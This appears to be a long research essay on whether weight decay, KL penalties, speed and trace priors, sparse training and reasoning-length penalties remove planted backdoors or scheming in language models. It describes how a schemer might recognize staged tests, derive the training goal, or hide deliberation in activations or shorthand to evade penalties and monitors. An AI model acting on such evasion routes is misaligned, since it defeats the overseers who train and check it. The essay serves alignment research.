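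The control shows only that 20 steps are too few for ordinary forgetting, and does not rule out the slow fading that Souly and colleagues saw over thousands of steps. But the comparison gives some idea of how much faster directed training works than the other two causes.

Removing one behaviour often suppressed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training against the German switch, or against either behaviour that changed letter case, also removed the French switch. The fixed sentences usually survived the removal of other behaviours. Bouger and colleagues found that removal spread from one behaviour to another when it changed the model's activations in a similar way to removing the other behaviour directly. It also spread more at higher learning rates and with a larger share of trigger examples. They did not vary weight decay.

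All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such sequence. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, removal spread noticeably in one direction and hardly at all in the other. To remove an unknown hidden behaviour this way, developers would need to plant one that works similarly inside the model.

Bouger and colleagues describe earlier research that helps explain why passive decay might do so little to some of these behaviours. In the Gaperon models, whose developers planted language switches during pretraining, the attention heads that respond to the trigger largely overlap with those that normally encode the output language. Most of the weights that produce such a switch are therefore in constant use, and decay can act only on the few that connect the trigger to them.

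Weight decay might still help indirectly. Models that Han and colleagues pretrained with strong decay learned more from later fine-tuning, so fine-tuning might also overwrite planted behaviours faster in them. This is only a guess, because their experiments included no planted behaviours.

### Planted reflexes and strategic reasoning

A planted behaviour is usually a reflex that the model has learned from many examples of a trigger followed by a response. A scheming model would work out what to do from its goals and its knowledge of its situation. There are reasons to expect this kind of reasoning to last longer than a reflex under further training.

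The trigger in most of these experiments is an arbitrary phrase that never appears in ordinary data, so further training on such data does nothing to maintain the model's ability to recognize it. A schemer would use general knowledge to recognize an opportunity to defect, and further training would maintain that knowledge and probably improve it. If the schemer also plans its defection with the same circuits it uses for ordinary planning, further training could remove the defection only by changing its goal, its relevant beliefs or its ability to plan.

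Scheming that arose by accident might fade more easily than a planted behaviour. Researchers train a planted behaviour until it works almost every time, whereas accidental scheming might be weak or inconsistent from the start. Scheming would also depend on several steps, and new training could break any of them. For example, safety training might change the model's goals without ever giving it an opportunity to defect. Changing goals would not remove a planted reflex, because a reflex doesn't depend on one.

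A schemer could also recognize a staged opportunity to misbehave and behave well, so directed training of the kind Bouger and colleagues used would have nothing to correct. A reflex, by contrast, responds whenever its trigger appears, including in the training examples meant to remove it.

The models with hidden reasoning in *Sleeper Agents* fall between these cases. Their hidden behaviours persisted more, which is some evidence that reasoning makes a behaviour harder to remove. But the models learned the reasoning from examples the researchers had prepared, so they may have been repeating a learned pattern more than drawing conclusions from goals of their own.

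Other evidence concerns broad tendencies not tied to a trigger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that differences in alignment that models acquired from their pretraining data persisted through post-training. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions and Python code to see whether tendencies that post-training had suppressed would return. The models mostly stayed as aligned or misaligned as before. Unrelated training evidently did not remove these tendencies, but they can affect a model's answers to ordinary questions, so they were not dormant like a planted behaviour waiting for its trigger.

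## How penalties toward a reference model preserve earlier computation

Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero. After pretraining, developers often add a penalty that instead pulls the model toward a frozen earlier copy of itself, called the reference model. This penalty tends to preserve computation that the current training does not need, so it counteracts the pressure to remove unused computation.

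### Reward with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response *y* to a prompt and receives a reward *R*(*y*). With a KL penalty, training maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(*y*) is the trained model's probability of giving the response *y*, π₀(*y*) is the reference model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability.

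The best trade-off for each prompt has an exact formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative of this objective with respect to each π(*y*) to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1:

π*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · e^(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Control theorists derived results of this form in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered them, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

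*Z* cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, *a* and *b*:

π*(*a*)/π*(*b*) = π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*) · e^((*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*))/β)

If both responses earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the penalty keeps their odds the same as in the reference model. If *a* earns 0.01 more and β is 0.1, the odds in favor of *a* are multiplied by e^0.1, an increase of about 10%.

How much it conserves depends heavily on β. The table gives the factor by which the odds change.

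| Reward gap | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 1.28 | about 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 12 | over 10⁴³ |

This lets us quantify what Carlsmith calls slack. Suppose a schemer's extra reasoning lowers its reward by 0.001. Without a penalty, a small but consistent gradient could keep acting against that reasoning for as long as training lasts. With β at 0.1, the penalty balances the gradient once the odds of the extra reasoning have fallen by about 1%, and more training doesn't lower them further.

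The formula assumes that the network can represent the ideal distribution, which may be false when β is small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training then tends to settle on a few correct answers and lose much of the reference model's variety. Under a weak penalty, even responses with equal reward may not keep their original odds relative to each other.

### Outputs on training prompts

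A KL penalty depends only on the model's outputs on the training prompts. If the model writes out its reasoning as part of the response, the penalty covers that text too, but not reasoning that stays in the activations. An honest model and a schemer with identical output probabilities incur the same penalty.

The penalty also doesn't depend on how the model would respond to prompts that training never includes. So it can't directly protect or weaken a dormant branch, such as a planted behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*, while the trigger is absent.

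A KL penalty toward a reference model can change which computation counts as used. In training on mathematics problems, a reward for correct answers may give no support to the circuits behind a model's polite tone. With the penalty, losing that tone changes the outputs and increases the loss, so the gradient maintains those circuits.

The protection may not extend much beyond the training prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on how much average reward a model can lose on an earlier task:

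loss of reward ≤ *B* · √(*H* · *D* / 2)

*B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum response length in tokens, and *D* is the average KL divergence per token on the earlier task. For rewards between 0 and 1, responses of 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001, the loss is at most about 0.07. But *D* has to be measured on the earlier task's prompts, and the usual penalty uses only the current task's prompts.

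One study tested the usual penalty toward a reference model by training vision-language models on five tasks in turn with GRPO, a common method that scores several responses to the same prompt against each other. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised final average accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%. Across three model sizes, though, it consistently reduced how well the models learned new tasks and did not consistently improve their final accuracy.

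### Pulling weights toward their starting values

Developers can also penalize changes to the weights themselves. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, compared the ordinary L2 penalty with a version they call L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

L2-SP penalty = (α/2) · (sum of (*w* − *w*₀)²)

Here *w*₀ is the weight's value before fine-tuning, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss does not depend on a weight, L2-SP moves it back toward *w*₀ instead of toward zero.

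Most weights fall between used and unused, and a simple approximation covers those as well. Suppose that the loss alone would be lowest at *w*\*, and that *h* measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from there. With L2-SP, the weight settles at

(*h*·*w*\* + α·*w*₀) / (*h* + α)

The formula for ordinary L2 is the same, with zero in place of *w*₀. When *h* is much larger than α, both penalties leave the weight near *w*\*. When *h* is zero, the weight stays at *w*₀ under L2-SP but goes to zero under L2.

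Li and colleagues fine-tuned image networks on new categories, then put the original output layer back and retested the networks on their original task. Accuracy fell by 14 to 24 percentage points with L2, but only by 4 to 5 with L2-SP. The networks trained with L2-SP also did better on the new tasks. The retest did not include networks trained without a penalty, so it does not show how much of the drop in accuracy under L2 came from weight decay and how much from overwriting.

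*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) includes that comparison for networks fine-tuned on one part of an image at a time. Adding L2 during fine-tuning made them forget more. The paper suggests that the easiest way to shrink the weights was to degrade the part of the image missing from the current data.

The most direct test comes from Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of those expansions. The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, but they continued to represent them internally as equivalent to the remaining ones for orders of magnitude more steps.

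The researchers then added either weight decay or a pull toward the starting weights. Neither changed how quickly the models stopped producing the deleted forms. Strong weight decay erased the unused representations after roughly one decay timescale, while a strong pull toward the starting weights preserved them throughout the run. This is good evidence that a small model can lose representations it doesn't use, and that the loss depends on where the penalty pulls the weights.

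Even without weight decay, random drift in the weights eventually erased the representations. Weak decay made little difference because the drift acted first. The number of steps drift took to erase the representations scaled with the inverse square of the learning rate, while the number needed to change the outputs scaled with the inverse. At a learning rate 100 times lower, the outputs would take 100 times as many steps to change, and the representations would take 10,000 times as many to disappear. Post-training often uses very low learning rates, so it may change a model's behaviour long before it erases the computation behind the old behaviour.

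Penalizing changes to the weights can hurt performance on new tasks. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP did worse than ordinary L2 when the new tasks were very different from the original one. A more selective penalty may avoid some of this harm. Luo, Wang and colleagues penalized changes only to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached a final accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best existing method they tested. Penalizing changes to an equal number of randomly chosen weights barely helped.

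### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Even without L2-SP, reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights almost where they were. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights appeared unchanged, versus 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

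The KL penalty had little effect on how many weights stayed the same. In a direct comparison, 69.8% were unchanged with the penalty and a cap on gradient size, and 68.8% without them. The source of the training text mattered much more. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on correct answers it had written itself, about 90% of the weights stayed the same.

Later work shows that weights appear unchanged partly because bfloat16 rounding can hide small updates, just as it can cancel weight decay. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest visible update at about 1/256 of a weight's size, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that weight could need about 80 full-sized steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

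Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement with a test designed for this format and found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two methods therefore remained, but most of the unchanged weights did change when they raised the learning rate. They argue that reinforcement learning consistently makes its larger changes in particular regions of a model, and that rounding hides the small changes elsewhere.

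*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that with more precise, 32-bit storage, more than 99.4% of the weights in a 30-billion-parameter model changed per step under five kinds of reinforcement learning. So this stage changes nearly all of the model, whereas the first study suggested that it leaves a large part untouched. Most weights change by less than about 0.4%, which is far too little to erase a circuit the way decay toward zero would. Small coordinated changes across many weights can still alter what a circuit does.

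### How much models forget

A model can lose abilities even when its weights change only slightly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When both methods reached the same level of new skill, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without a KL penalty.

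Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so it mostly reweights what the model already does. For rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, they proved that an idealized version of this training converges to the fully correct solution closest to the original model in KL divergence. If the network could represent any distribution, this solution would be the original model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up, so correct answers would keep their relative odds, as they do under an explicit penalty.

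In a small image classifier, the KL divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the total change in the weights. In language models, the divergence explained 71%. Supervised fine-tuning also caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues chose its labels to minimize the divergence, so keeping outputs close to the original model's seems to matter more than the training method.

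Later tests support part of this. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that larger KL divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each comparison had only six data points. Luo, Wang and colleagues found substantial forgetting under reinforcement learning when the tasks were newer and more varied. In their 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on a task fell by 11 points with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and by 22 points with supervised fine-tuning between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence.

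### Which recipes still use a KL penalty

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the KL penalty as part of the published GRPO recipe for DeepSeek-R1. Many newer recipes omit it. Luo, Wang and colleagues note that two of GRPO's successors, DAPO and GSPO, have no KL term.

Developers leave out the penalty toward a reference model for different reasons. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero because the penalty would limit exploration of new ways to reason. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the reference model because it would not fit in memory alongside the model being trained. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) omits the penalty in its main runs.

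Some training methods keep a weak penalty or change the reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a penalty strength of 0.001 for a language model on school mathematics. In experiments with models trained from scratch, it uses 0.04 and penalizes departures from the recent version of the model that wrote the responses. Without the penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when rewards were rare.

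A penalty toward a recent version of the model stabilizes training but preserves much less of the earlier computation over a long run. If each round of training reached the optimum and the resulting model became the reference for the next round, the changes in odds would multiply. With β at 0.1, the odds between two outputs whose rewards differ by 0.01 would change by about 10% in one round but more than sevenfold after 20.

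These are mostly research recipes, and leading laboratories may use different ones. Still, reinforcement learning on language models does not always involve a fixed reference model.

### Conserving good and bad dispositions

How preserving earlier computation affects safety depends on what is in the reference model. Suppose pretraining left it with a misaligned disposition, and on some prompts the training reward gives responses the same score whether or not they come from this disposition. A strong KL penalty would preserve the disposition on those prompts, whereas reinforcement learning without the penalty might happen to displace it.

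The penalty can preserve a benign disposition by the same mathematics. If a flawed reward is 0.01 higher for confident bluffing than for honestly admitting uncertainty, a penalty with β = 0.1 limits the shift toward bluffing to about 10%. Without the penalty, continued training could make bluffing dominant.

The penalty makes it easier to suppress a rare behaviour than to make one common. Suppose the reference model gives a bad response 1% of the time, and that response earns 0.5 less reward than the alternatives. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives it about 0.007% of the time. If the reference model gives a different bad response 0.01% of the time, and that response is mistakenly assigned 0.5 more reward than the alternatives, its frequency rises only to about 1.5%. Training with a KL penalty can therefore remove a misaligned disposition, but only where the resulting behaviour earns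 clearly less reward.

The effect of L2-SP also depends on when a scheming circuit forms. If the circuit is already in the reference model, L2-SP preserves it even when it is idle. If the circuit forms during later training and then becomes idle, L2-SP pulls its weights back to the values they had before it formed. This would erase the new circuit while leaving older ones alone, which weight decay cannot do. But at typical post-training settings, the erasure would be just as slow as with weight decay.

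However, staying close to a benign model does not reliably keep out new biases. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on number sequences written by another model that had been told to love cats. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the fine-tuned model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When the researchers restricted the change to each weight matrix to a single direction, it did so 87% of the time.

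Explicit penalties on the size of the change also strengthened the transfer, as did a stronger KL penalty in a related experiment with pairs of better and worse answers. Feng and colleagues suspect that regularization favours simple changes, and that a general liking for cats fits the data more simply than many small adjustments to number sequences do. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a KL penalty had the opposite effect, confining a model's misalignment to a narrow task. Which effect dominates may depend on how complex the bias is, but Feng and colleagues have only preliminary evidence for this.

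## Penalties designed to disfavour deceptive models

Developers use weight decay, dropout and KL penalties because they improve training, and any effect on scheming is a by-product. A few safety researchers have instead proposed penalties aimed at deception. These penalize something a deceptive model might need more of than an honest one, such as running time or rarely used parts of the network. Sparse training and penalties on the length of written reasoning have other purposes, but they might also affect hidden computation.

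### The hope that small programs are honest

Much of this work goes back to *Open question*, in which Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest logic circuit that solves some problem could contain a daemon. A logic circuit is a fixed arrangement of True/False gates, and a daemon, as he used the term, is a goal-directed process that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own ends.

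Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well would not contain a daemon. If a daemon reasons its way through "Should I predict well?", someone could replace that reasoning with the fixed answer "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and could never decide to stop predicting well. He could not prove this, partly because a daemon's computation might be so scrambled that no efficient method could find the smaller circuit, even if that circuit exists. He also thought the question mattered mainly for the ideas it might produce, since almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simple programs and not just fast ones.

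Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) lists several ways a speed prior can measure speed: the number of gates, the longest path through them, and the number of steps a program takes, either in the worst case or on average. The difference between worst case and average matters for scheming. If the penalty depends only on the longest run, a schemer can deliberate without penalty on easy inputs, where it has time to spare. A penalty on the average would also apply to that deliberation.

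Ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to use fewer steps than its layers allow. Developers could add pressure by running a small network repeatedly on its own output, starting with few passes and adding more until it does the task well. They could also attach output layers partway through a network and penalize late answers. Elhoushi and colleagues trained intermediate layers to predict the next word in roughly this way, but for efficiency rather than safety.

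Both methods are coarse. One extra pass through a network may add enough computation to make both an honest solution and a scheming one possible at once. An early-exit penalty depends on the layer at which the answer appears, so it doesn't penalize scheming that runs alongside the task in the same layers.

### How much speed would have to count

Training that favours fast solutions also favours solutions that are simple to describe. Three idealized models show how these two preferences interact.

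| Model | Goals it stores | Extra steps at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The training goal | None |
| Schemer that derives the training goal | Its own, simpler goal | Works out what training rewards |
| Schemer that stores the training goal | Both | Checks whether to defect |

The schemer that stores both goals does worse than the honest model on both counts, if only slightly. The schemer that derives the training goal saves on description and pays in time. Suppose the training goal takes *C* more bits to describe than the schemer's own goal, deriving it takes *s* steps, and each step counts as much as *g* bits. The honest model wins if

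*g* · *s* > *C*

If *C* were 50 bits and *s* were ten steps, each step would have to count for more than five bits. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Hubinger mainly worries that *C* has no obvious limit, because what developers want could be very complicated. They could raise *g* to compensate, but if training penalizes time heavily enough, the best program is a table of memorized answers.

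The pressure is even weaker if a schemer can keep notes, because it then has to derive the training goal only once. If it reuses the result for 1,000 decisions, the ten steps average 0.01 steps per decision. Even without notes, the extra computation may be small. Carlsmith estimated that deciding to play along takes about 0.1% of a model's computation.

### Fast programs that search for other programs

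Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gave a different reason for doubt. Some tasks amount to learning problems, such as "classify this image according to these examples". The fastest way to handle many such tasks may be to search for a program that fits the examples and then run it, as human engineers do. The fastest search returns whichever program it can find soonest, which is probably a simple program and not necessarily the fastest one. Hubinger thinks that simple programs for complex tasks are likely to be deceptive. The outer program would then be as small as possible and still end up running a deceptive one.

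He also gave a formal version. Suppose the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score on a set of tasks works by searching, and that on one task its search finds a deceptive program. Now define a single large task that starts by picking one of the original tasks at random. Scoring well on the large task is the same as scoring well on average across the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. The smallest solution to the large task therefore behaves deceptively.

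The proof is sound but establishes little. A commenter pointed out that it doesn't use the definition of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property, and that it doesn't use the assumption about search either. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can misbehave, so can the smallest circuit for one task. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general than he had presented it. He said the search story was meant to make the starting assumption plausible, so the argument depends on how convincing that story is.

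Another commenter doubted this story, arguing that if a penalty on computation removes scheming because scheming is surplus, it should also remove the search and leave only the search's result. The commenter's example was that people use machine learning because they can't write a good image classifier directly, but one written directly would run faster. Hubinger replied that stored results take more room as the number of problems grows, while a learning method stays the same size. He would be surprised if anything did much better than gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter accepted that a lookup table would lose on unlimited inputs, but still expected the fastest solution to be a collection of good heuristics rather than a search.

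I don't consider this settled, though neither side depends on an extreme claim. Trained networks do learn from examples in their prompts, as Singh and colleagues' transformers did. But copying a label from an earlier example is very different from searching for a new program with its own goals, and the counterexample requires something closer to that search.

One fix would be a penalty that a model also applies to its own internal searches. Hubinger lists this as an open problem. There might be some natural pressure toward this, because people who understand why a penalized search is safer should trust its answers more. That would help only if they knew which kind of search the model had used.

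### What a speed penalty does to capability

Fast programs often generalize badly. Hubinger gives the example of simulating spheres bouncing around in a box. If the spheres in the training data only ever hit their near neighbours, a simple program would still check every pair for collisions, whereas a fast program would check only neighbouring pairs. With 100 spheres, that would reduce the number of pairs to check from 4,950 to 300 if each sphere has six neighbours. The fast program would be right throughout training but fail once the spheres started to mix. A program penalized for running time might also replace a loop with a fixed number of repetitions, which would be enough for every training example but too few for a harder one. More varied training data would reduce both problems.

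Hubinger also points to double descent, in which a network's error on new data often falls as the network gets larger, rises to a peak at about the size where it can just fit its training data, then falls again. If size stands for running time, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one at the peak. A commenter objected that these experiments usually vary a network's width, which hardly affects how many steps it takes. Hubinger had anticipated part of this objection, noting that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so developers could probably penalize depth alone with little loss in performance. But a shallow, wide network can still do a lot of parallel computation, including scheming alongside the task.

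The nearest experimental result in language models comes from Elhoushi and colleagues, whose method lowered Llama 3 8B's performance far more on school mathematics than on everyday common sense. If pressure toward early answers caused that loss, a speed penalty would hurt multi-step reasoning in general, which includes most of what makes a model useful.

In 2022, Hubinger thought that a push toward speed would probably make models somewhat safer but could also make them less competitive, and that it was unlikely to solve the problem by itself. He has since said he no longer thinks a preference for small circuits gets rid of deceptive alignment.

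### Penalizing gates that training rarely exercises

A penalty could target disuse more directly. Adam Jermyn's *Training Trace Priors*, whose comments contain the original "use it or lose it" exchange, proposes recording the output of every gate in a logic circuit during training and penalizing gates whose output rarely changes. A gate for "defect now" would always output False in training, so the penalty should apply to it.

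The first version of the rule favours gates that are True half the time. It measures this by entropy, which is 1 bit for a gate with even odds and about 0.01 bits for one that is True once in 1,000 examples. Jermyn rejects this version because it penalizes good designs, such as a separate part for recognizing dogs in a classifier that sees many cats and few dogs.

The version he prefers sets a minimum:

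over the last *N* training evaluations, each gate must be True at least *q* times and False at least *q* times

A gate that meets both conditions incurs no penalty, however uneven its output. With *N* at a million and *q* at 100, a gate could be True on only one example in 10,000 and still avoid the penalty. Raising *q* makes the rule stricter. With *q* fixed, collecting more data allows gates to respond to rarer events without being penalized.

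Neurons do not output True or False, so Jermyn suggests counting a neuron as on when its total input is positive. Training would then strengthen all the neuron's outgoing weights the first *q* times it is on and the first *q* times it is off. He would ignore activity early in training, when a network is still mostly random. A commenter doubted that gradient descent could implement a counting rule like this, and Jermyn agreed that a method that breeds and selects whole networks would be cleaner.

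The most serious objection, which Jermyn raised himself, is that the model's test for deployment could move around the network, a problem that also affects the weight-decay proposal. Every gate would then be used often for other work, and the rule would not flag any of them. A commenter noted a close parallel in computer security, where attackers can assemble a harmful program from fragments of software already on a machine, so that its individual operations look much like those of ordinary software.

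The same commenter described a network with two branches, where every neuron in the second branch does the opposite of its partner in the first. On each input, the network randomly selects one branch to perform the real computation and discards the other's output. Every neuron is therefore on exactly half the time, whatever the network computes, so even the strict first version of the rule would not penalize it.

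Jermyn accepted the counterexample but was not very worried by it, because it doubles the size of the circuit, which an ordinary size penalty would discourage. Checking pairs of gates would also expose it, since the two gates in each pair always have opposite outputs. He worried more about subtler arrangements, such as a network that runs an internal program line by line, which might evade the rule with a few extra gates. He therefore estimated that the known versions of the rule provide only "a few bits" of pressure away from deception. Each bit halves the odds of a deceptive solution relative to an honest one, so three bits would cut those odds by a factor of eight. That would be worth having if it had no drawbacks, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about how likely scheming is in the first place.

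The penalty probably has side effects. A newly initialized network violates the first version of the rule almost everywhere, long before it can deceive anyone. If the penalty is strong, the network has to satisfy the rule before it can learn the task. The commenter expected this to produce a tangled representation that gets around the rule, and pointed out that honest and deceptive networks would both have such representations by the time deception became possible. Jermyn replied that the second version puts less pressure on a network to distort its representations, but agreed that a rule that works well for logic circuits can work badly for neural networks.

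A penalty on rarely used parts of a model also has a drawback that the thread does not discuss. Some of those parts are useful, such as whatever makes a model refuse an unusual and dangerous request, and the penalty does not distinguish them from a plan to defect.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Jermyn's rule needs a record of what every part of a network does. Sparse training instead limits the number of parts by keeping most of the network's weights at exactly zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, reports the most developed experiment on networks with very few connections. They used sparse training to make networks easier to understand, not to prevent deception.

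They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After each AdamW step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually during training until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform it well while every other component's output was fixed at its average. In sparse models, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit's components from a model badly damaged its performance on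 the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records which kind, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A second circuit averages over the preceding text to count how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long enough list would dilute the average and cause the model to make mistakes. It did, and long lists caused the same problem in ordinary models of similar ability.

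Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost" but accepts it because zeroing weights is a straightforward way to be sure that stray interactions between them are gone.

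This kind of training has one advantage over weight decay for removing a dormant branch. Decay only shrinks an idle weight, whereas this training removes it completely once it falls out of the top 0.1%, and every idle weight that stays takes a place that a useful one could have had. But the rule selects weights by size, not use, so a large idle weight keeps its place until decay shrinks it or other weights outgrow it. The number of places in each matrix is also fixed in advance, so the rule fills them all even if the model's honest work needs fewer. The experiments measured how compactly the models did things they were demonstrably doing, not whether training had removed anything unused.

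Finding a dormant branch would also be harder than finding the circuit for quotation marks. The search for a circuit starts from a task, and a hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger provides no task to start from, so developers would have to read the weights directly. Gao and colleagues are hopeful that this could work for the quotation-mark circuit, whose main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which the circuit uses. They think the list-counting circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. Its main parts have 283 such connections, and smaller parts that they left out of their explanation add another 1,217.

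Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao and colleagues' *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, asked how the method would scale to the circuitry for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than a couple of neurons. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate a large ordinary one on a single important subject, such as deception. They showed in small models that changing one component of a linked sparse model could steer the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark, but they call this result preliminary.

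### Circuits the model does not use

The extracted circuits may also be partly an artefact of the search. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small sparse models on stories in a children's style and reproduced the main result, finding that sparse models usually had smaller circuits and that the circuits looked sensible. But Drori also found four kinds of mismatch between these circuits and what the full models were doing.

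The most striking example uses a nonsensical task. The model normally completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. No model would have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 components that got more than 95% of the answers right, compared with about ten components for the real task. Switching off selected parts of the network had in effect created a new program from the parts that remained.

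In another circuit, an attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, although in the full model it attended specifically to the name. Some components also represented different things before and after the search. One distinguished questions from statements in the extracted circuit but not in the full model.

The last test is the most relevant to deception, because it uses inputs that the search did not cover. Drori searched for circuits using sentences with two people of opposite sex, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the model should continue with "her". A circuit can get these right by choosing the pronoun that matches the first person's sex or the one opposite to the second person's. The full model mostly did the former, since it was still right 81% of the time when both people had the same sex. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target accuracy, but many of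 those produced a circuit that used the second rule and failed almost completely on same-sex pairs. Someone who inspected such a circuit would have wrongly predicted how the full model behaves on those pairs.

Part of the problem is the normalization effect that Rushing and Nanda found behind some apparent self-repair. With most of the network off, the final layer amplifies whatever remains, so a few components can seem sufficient when they are not. When Drori held the amplification at its original level, the circuits became much larger but did not consistently generalize better. Drori may also have made the problem worse by switching components off completely to get smaller circuits, instead of fixing them at their averages as Gao and colleagues had. A commenter proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the supposedly irrelevant components to leave on and tries to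 make the explanation fail.

Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. I agree. But the flaw matters for anyone looking for deception, because a search aimed at deceptive behaviour might assemble a deceptive circuit from the parts of an honest model, and a search on ordinary inputs might produce a reassuring circuit that the model does not use.

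Earlier work searched one task at a time. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) instead uses an automated pipeline built on language models to test whether individual weights make sense over the whole training distribution. This is closer to what developers would need to find a behaviour that nobody knows how to trigger, although a dormant weight might still show nothing distinctive on training data.

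Tools that leave the original model dense have a similar weakness. A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute network that reproduces a model's internal signals using few active features at a time. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested transcoders on a toy logic problem with a known solution and found that they can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers. A schemer infers from its own goal that it should behave well in training. That inference takes several steps, so a transcoder could replace it with shortcuts that look like plain good behaviour.

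### Penalizing the length of written reasoning

The most practical speed penalty applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Every extra word costs money and time, so developers have commercial reasons to discourage long reasoning. The simplest form is

reward = score for the answer − *c* · (number of tokens)

If *c* is 0.0001 per token and a schemer spends 100 more tokens than an honest model deciding whether to comply with training, it earns 0.01 less reward. A strong KL penalty would limit the effect of such a small gap, but without one, training can keep reducing the extra text until it is gone.

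The penalty removes the text, but the computation behind it may have moved elsewhere. Because the penalty does not depend on computation inside a forward pass, a model can avoid it by deliberating in its activations instead of in writing. A single forward pass is too short for long plans, but the decision to pretend to comply would easily fit. The model could also learn to act on the conclusion without deriving it, or to write the same reasoning in a shorthand that people find harder to follow. In all of these cases, developers have less to read, while the model's disposition to defect could be as strong as before.

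A length penalty also applies to useful reasoning. A model uses tokens to double-check its work or consider whether a request is harmful, and training will discourage this unless it improves the model's score by more than the penalty. A length penalty therefore makes most sense against scheming that is too long to fit in a forward pass, such as planning an elaborate cover-up, but leaving that reasoning visible and reading it may work better than penalizing it.

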